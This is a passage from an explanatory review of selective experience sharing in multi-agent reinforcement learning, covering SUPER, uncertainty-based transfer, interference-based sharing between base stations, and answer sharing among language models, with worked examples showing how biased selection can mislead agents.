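For example, suppose β is 20% and the last ten errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0. The quantile threshold is the second largest error, 0.9, so the agent does not share a new transition with an error of 0.8. The Gaussian threshold is the mean plus 0.84 times the variance, or 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.3 = 0.75, so the agent shares the transition. (The formula would normally use the standard deviation, which gives 0.96.) Under the stochastic rule, the agent aims to share two transitions in ten, and the errors add up to 5. If the probability is proportional to the error, the agent shares the transition with a probability of 2 × 0.8/5 = 32%.

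Under the Gaussian rule, agents often shared more transitions than intended. With a target of 0.01%, they shared about 1%. This would happen if large TD errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. If TD errors followed an exponential distribution, for example, a threshold meant to select 0.01% of transitions would select 0.9%.

The stochastic rule did no better than the other two and sometimes did worse, although random selection usually works better in prioritized replay. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that this is because a transition gets only one chance to be shared, whereas a lone agent that misses an important transition can replay it later.

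### Gains over sharing nothing and sharing everything

SUPER requires agents with the same observations and actions, in an environment that reacts identically to each of them. To meet this condition in a two-player version of the Atari game Space Invaders, Gerstgrasser and colleagues added a coloured bar that showed which player an agent controlled, and swapped the players at random between episodes. They also tested three tasks from MeltingPot, a collection of social situations such as joint mining, and three grid-world tasks:

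- In Pursuit, eight pursuers chase 30 randomly moving evaders, and at least two must surround an evader to catch it.
- In Battle, two teams of six fight each other.
- In Adversarial-Pursuit, eight prey learn to avoid four predators.

In the last two tasks, only one team learned during the main experiment, against pretrained opponents. The table shows the learning agents' total reward, averaged over three runs, with the quantile rule and β = 10%.

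| Task | Training steps | No sharing | SUPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 800,000 | 181.4 | 454.5 |
| Battle | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Battle | 300,000 | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| Adversarial-Pursuit | 300,000 | −719.8 | −506.3 |

The gain in Pursuit is more than 40 times the standard deviation between runs. In Battle, much of the early advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps, so SUPER mainly sped up learning there. The quantile and Gaussian rules beat independent learning in all seven tasks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tuned the settings for independent learners and kept them for SUPER, so better tuning does not explain the gains.

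To test whether the selection mattered, the experiments also included agents that shared a small random fraction of their transitions. Neither this nor sharing everything gave a significant gain in Pursuit or Battle. In Pursuit, SUPER worked best when agents shared between 1% and 10% of their transitions.

Sharing even 10% of transitions adds a lot of data when there are many senders. Each of the eight pursuers receives 0.7 transitions for every one it collects, so about 41% of the new data in its buffer comes from others. If all of them share everything, that rises to 88%, and a buffer of 120,000 transitions covers only the last 15,000 steps, compared with 120,000 without sharing. Having less room for an agent's own data may partly explain why sharing everything failed, but it cannot explain the failure of random sharing, which added much less data.

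### The apparent conflict over deep Q-learning

According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Christianos and colleagues had found that sharing experience did not improve deep Q-learning. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose own agents did benefit from sharing, suggest that the earlier agents did not because they shared indiscriminately.

The conflict is smaller than this suggests. Christianos and colleagues found that sharing helped their agents in foraging but not, on average, in the warehouse, so indiscriminate sharing can help in some tasks and not in others. They concluded only that sharing helped Q-learning less than it helped SEAC. Their agents also kept separate buffers, so shared data could not push out an agent's own data.

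A more serious conflict concerns TD error. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Souza, Ramos and Ralha, 2019) tested two deep Q-learners that shared up to 128 transitions after every episode. Each agent had its own copy of Cart-Pole, where a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The table shows the average number of episodes an agent needed to master the task, with 1,000 recorded for agents that had not succeeded by then.

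| Type of replay | What the partner sends | Episodes | Failures per 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | 318 | 0 |
| Uniform | Random transitions | 318 | 0 |
| Uniform | Transitions the receiver lacks | 154 | 0 |
| Prioritized | Nothing | 300 | 0 |
| Prioritized | Transitions with high TD error | 460 | 26 |
| Prioritized | High TD error, among those the receiver lacks | 207 | 5 |

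With prioritized replay and no sharing, every agent mastered the task, so the 26 failures came from what the partner sent. Souza and colleagues suspect that new arrivals, which enter the buffer with the highest priority, kept the agents from replaying older experience. Their agents also chose what to send from the whole buffer after every episode, so they could send the same transition repeatedly, whereas SUPER sends each one at most once, while it is new.

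In the most successful method, agents requested the experience they lacked. Each agent divided the possible states into a grid and counted its transitions for every combination of cell and action. It then requested experience for combinations with ten or fewer transitions, and its partner sent a random selection of matching experience. Having more than one partner helped little. The median fell from 254 episodes for a lone agent to 111 with two agents and 99 with four, but rose to 123 with ten.

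### A temporary source

*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna and Dusparic, 2023) uses both the sender's uncertainty and the receiver's. As in Parallel Transfer Learning, agents share while they are all still learning, but they share transitions instead of Q-values, and at each exchange one agent becomes the source for all the others.

Each agent estimates its uncertainty with two extra neural networks. One has fixed random parameters, and the other learns to reproduce its output. The gap between their outputs is large for unfamiliar inputs and shrinks as those inputs become familiar. In the original technique, random network distillation, the input is only the state. Castagna and Dusparic use the whole transition, so an agent that knows a state well can still be uncertain about a new action there. When they repeated one action 250 times and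 then switched to another, their uncertainty estimate rose sharply, while the original estimate stayed flat.

The method works as follows:

1. Each agent labels every new transition with its uncertainty at that moment and stores it in a transfer buffer.
2. After a fixed number of episodes, the agents choose a source. It is either the agent with the lowest average uncertainty in its buffer or the one with the highest recent returns.
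3. Every other agent calculates its own uncertainty about the source's transitions and subtracts the source's label. A large difference means that the transition is familiar to the source but not to the receiver.
4. Each receiver takes a fixed number of transitions and learns from them. It can take those with the largest differences, a random selection from those above the median, or those with the highest combined score for difference and TD error. This TD error is the receiver's own.

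Suppose the source offers three transitions:

| Transition | Source's uncertainty | Receiver's uncertainty | Difference | Receiver's TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A receiver that selects one transition by difference alone chooses X. A receiver that uses the combined score first rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1. X then scores 1.11 and Y scores 1.57, so it chooses Y.

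Choosing the least uncertain source can favor an agent with little to teach, such as a robot that has low average uncertainty because it never leaves a familiar corridor. The uncertainty labels also stay fixed, so a transition from early in training keeps a high label even if the source has since learned that situation well.

### Results in four environments

Castagna and Dusparic compared their method with independent learning and with two kinds of advice, in which an uncertain agent receives a recommended action. The advice came either from the other learners or from three agents that had finished training.

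In Cart-Pole, five agents each learned in a separate copy of the task. All the methods performed similarly, and sharing sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The benefits of sharing appeared only after about 1,400 of the 1,800 episodes and generally grew as agents shared more transitions.

The predator-prey task had two teams of four predators on a 12 by 12 grid, and only one team shared experience. The 18 combinations of source, selection rule and number of transitions gave nearly the same median results, though taking the transitions with the largest differences in uncertainty generally worked best and random selection worst. Taking 500 transitions at a time did about as well as taking 5,000, so most of the additional data was unnecessary.

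The clearest gain came in Half Field Offense, a simulated soccer task with three attackers and two defenders. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 episodes, attackers that shared experience scored about twice as often as independent ones. Attackers advised by trained agents did much better early on but stopped improving after about 7,000 episodes, and the sharing attackers had caught up by the end.

Each attacker received 100 transitions every 400 episodes, or about 4,500 in total, which is very little data for such a large gain. Castagna and Dusparic ran each method ten times, but they did not test attackers that received 100 random transitions from a random teammate, so the experiment cannot show how much the selection contributed.

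Castagna's 2025 thesis, which has the same title, adds a ride-sharing simulation as a fourth environment. Castagna reports that the method matches or beats the other transfer methods in all four, with larger gains in more complex environments. In the 2023 results for Half Field Offense, however, it matches or beats expert advice only at the end of training. The link between complexity and larger gains is also tentative, because the environments differ in many other ways, including the learning algorithm.

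### Base stations that interfere

In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, Dahal and Vaezi (2025) select experience by how strongly agents affect one another. Each agent controls a mobile-phone base station and adjusts the power and direction of the signal to each of its users. A strong signal helps the station's own users but can interfere with users in the neighbouring cell.

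A station can calculate this interference from what its own users' phones report. For example, if a phone receives a signal of 100 units and the ratio of signal to interference plus noise is 10, interference and noise add up to 10 units. If noise accounts for 1 unit and the station's signals to its other users for 6, the remaining 3 come from the neighbouring cell. The station shares the transition if this interference exceeds −110 dBm, roughly the noise level.

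Dahal and Vaezi simulated two cells with three moving users each. The stations shared nothing in about 75% of cases, yet reached 98% of the spectral efficiency (data rate per unit of radio spectrum) they had when sharing everything. Stations that never shared did clearly worse.

Here selection reduced communication, but sharing everything still gave a slightly better final result. In Pursuit, by contrast, agents that shared everything did no better than independent ones. Dahal and Vaezi did not test sharing a random 25% of transitions, so their result does not show that interference is a good way to choose which ones to share. Because they tested only two cells, their result is also weak evidence about networks in which each station has many neighbours.

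Under the published reward formula, a station receives a penalty of −100 whenever interference from the other cell reaches the same −110 dBm threshold that the sharing rule uses, so the stations would share only failures. The shared record contains the sender's action but not the neighbour's, although the neighbour's signal caused the interference. A receiver could therefore learn to avoid a harmless action because the sender happened to take it while the neighbour was interfering.

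### Language models that share answers

*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) applied selective sharing to language models. In its method, SAPO, each model answers its own questions and shares the questions and answers as text. It then trains on a mixture of its own and other models' answers. The models do not interact within a task, and an automatic checker scores the answers.

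The experiments used eight copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters and nine kinds of generated problem, such as arithmetic, logic and calendar puzzles. Each model trained for 2,000 rounds, answering eight questions per round eight times each. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for the same question. If two of the eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

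The models discarded shared answers with zero advantage and chose at random from the rest. The table shows the total reward for each mixture.

| Own questions | Other models' questions | Total reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | 52% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | 68% |

Amico and colleagues attribute the gains to discoveries that spread through the group. The models learned the correct answer format from one another, so they didn't need a separate reward for formatting.

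However, some of the gain probably comes from the filter, because models that trained alone had to keep their uninformative questions. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers right. All eight answers to a question are wrong 66% of the time, so a model training alone learns from only about 2.7 of its eight questions. With four questions of its own and four that passed the filter, it learns from about 5.3. The filter alone could therefore double the amount of useful data. A fairer comparison would let the model training alone generate extra questions and discard the uninformative ones.

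Relying too much on others made learning unstable. When each model used six outside questions, rewards rose and fell sharply during training. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models learned from worse models' answers, and that the shared pool deteriorated because each model contributed so little. The 5% example illustrates the second problem. Each model answers only two questions, so the other seven contribute 14 in total. Fewer than five of those are informative, but each model needs six.

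In a public demonstration, thousands of volunteers trained models on their own computers. Models like those in the experiments did significantly better with sharing after about 175 rounds, but a stronger model with 0.6 billion parameters did equally well without sharing. These models picked shared answers at random, without the filter, which may have limited the benefit. The volunteers chose their own models and hardware, so this comparison is less controlled than the main experiment.

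### Help only after failure

*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later extended sharing to models of different sizes and families, which learn from each other's checked answers. It notes that SAPO's controlled experiments used identical models.

*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of sharing experience between a model specialised in mathematics and a general one. Both models answered the same questions and trained with GRPO.

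- Each model trained on all of its partner's answers as well as its own.
- Each model trained only on its own answers, but judged them against both models' rewards. If it failed and its partner succeeded, its answers counted as worse than average, but it did not see a correct one.
- A model received one correct answer from its partner, and only if all its own answers to that question were wrong.

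Giving a model its partner's correct answer after the model failed produced the best average results and reached the final accuracy of separate training noticeably sooner. Using all the partner's answers helped the stronger model during parts of training, but it held back the weaker one and lowered the average. Sharing only rewards kept training stable and did slightly better than separate training for most of the run. Each result in this comparison comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

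The learner also receives less of this kind of help as it improves. With eight answers per question, a model that is right 5% of the time gets all eight wrong on 66% of questions. A model that is right half the time gets all eight wrong on only 0.4%, so it learns almost entirely from its own answers.

### When the selected experience misleads

A high TD error can mean that the sender has found something new, but it can also come from chance. Suppose eight robots each have their own doorway, and at every doorway the neighbour gives way 90% of the time. Entering is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.6. Once a robot has learned these values, a success has a TD error of only 0.1 and a failure 0.9. If each robot enters 100 times and shares the 10% of entries with the largest errors, it sends only its ten failures.

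Each robot then has its own 100 entries and 70 failures from the others. If it replays every transition equally often, it estimates the value of entering at 90/170 = 0.53 and takes the detour. Sharing everything would have given the correct value, 0.9. All the doorways are alike, so the error comes entirely from the selection. Watkins and Dayan's proof requires unbiased samples of what follows an action, and choosing transitions by their outcome violates that condition.

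Prioritized replay can correct this bias by giving less weight to transitions that it replays more often, but SUPER has no such correction for transitions that an agent never sent. The bias does little harm when most surprising transitions are rare successes that agents need to discover, as captures in Pursuit probably are, but it matters more when a familiar action has random outcomes.

A high TD error can also come from a difference in dynamics. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call the sender's TD error "merely a heuristic" and do not expect it to work when agents' situations are entirely different. They suggest using the receiver's TD error instead, but this can also fail. Suppose robot B, whose neighbour gives way 20% of the time, is offered data from robot A, whose neighbour gives way 90% of the time. B values entering at 0.2, so A's successes have an error of 0.8 and its failures an error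 of 0.2. B would choose the successes, which are the transitions most likely to mislead it.

Castagna and Dusparic's measure could have the same effect. A has experience of successful entries and B does not, so their uncertainty differs most on A's successes. A's confidence comes from experience with its own doorway, so it doesn't show that B's doorway is similar. Castagna and Dusparic avoid this problem by assuming that all agents face the same transition probabilities and rewards.

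Souza and colleagues' requests are safer in one respect, because the receiver chooses states and actions without regard to the outcome. The transitions it receives are therefore a fair sample if the doorways are alike, though it can still receive the wrong data if they differ.

B could test whether A's data fits by comparing outcomes. If B has entered its doorway ten times and succeeded twice, the chance of so few successes would be less than one in a million if the doorway were like A's, so B should reject A's data. But this test requires B to have tried the same action in the same state, and an agent has the most to gain from others' experience where it has none of its own.
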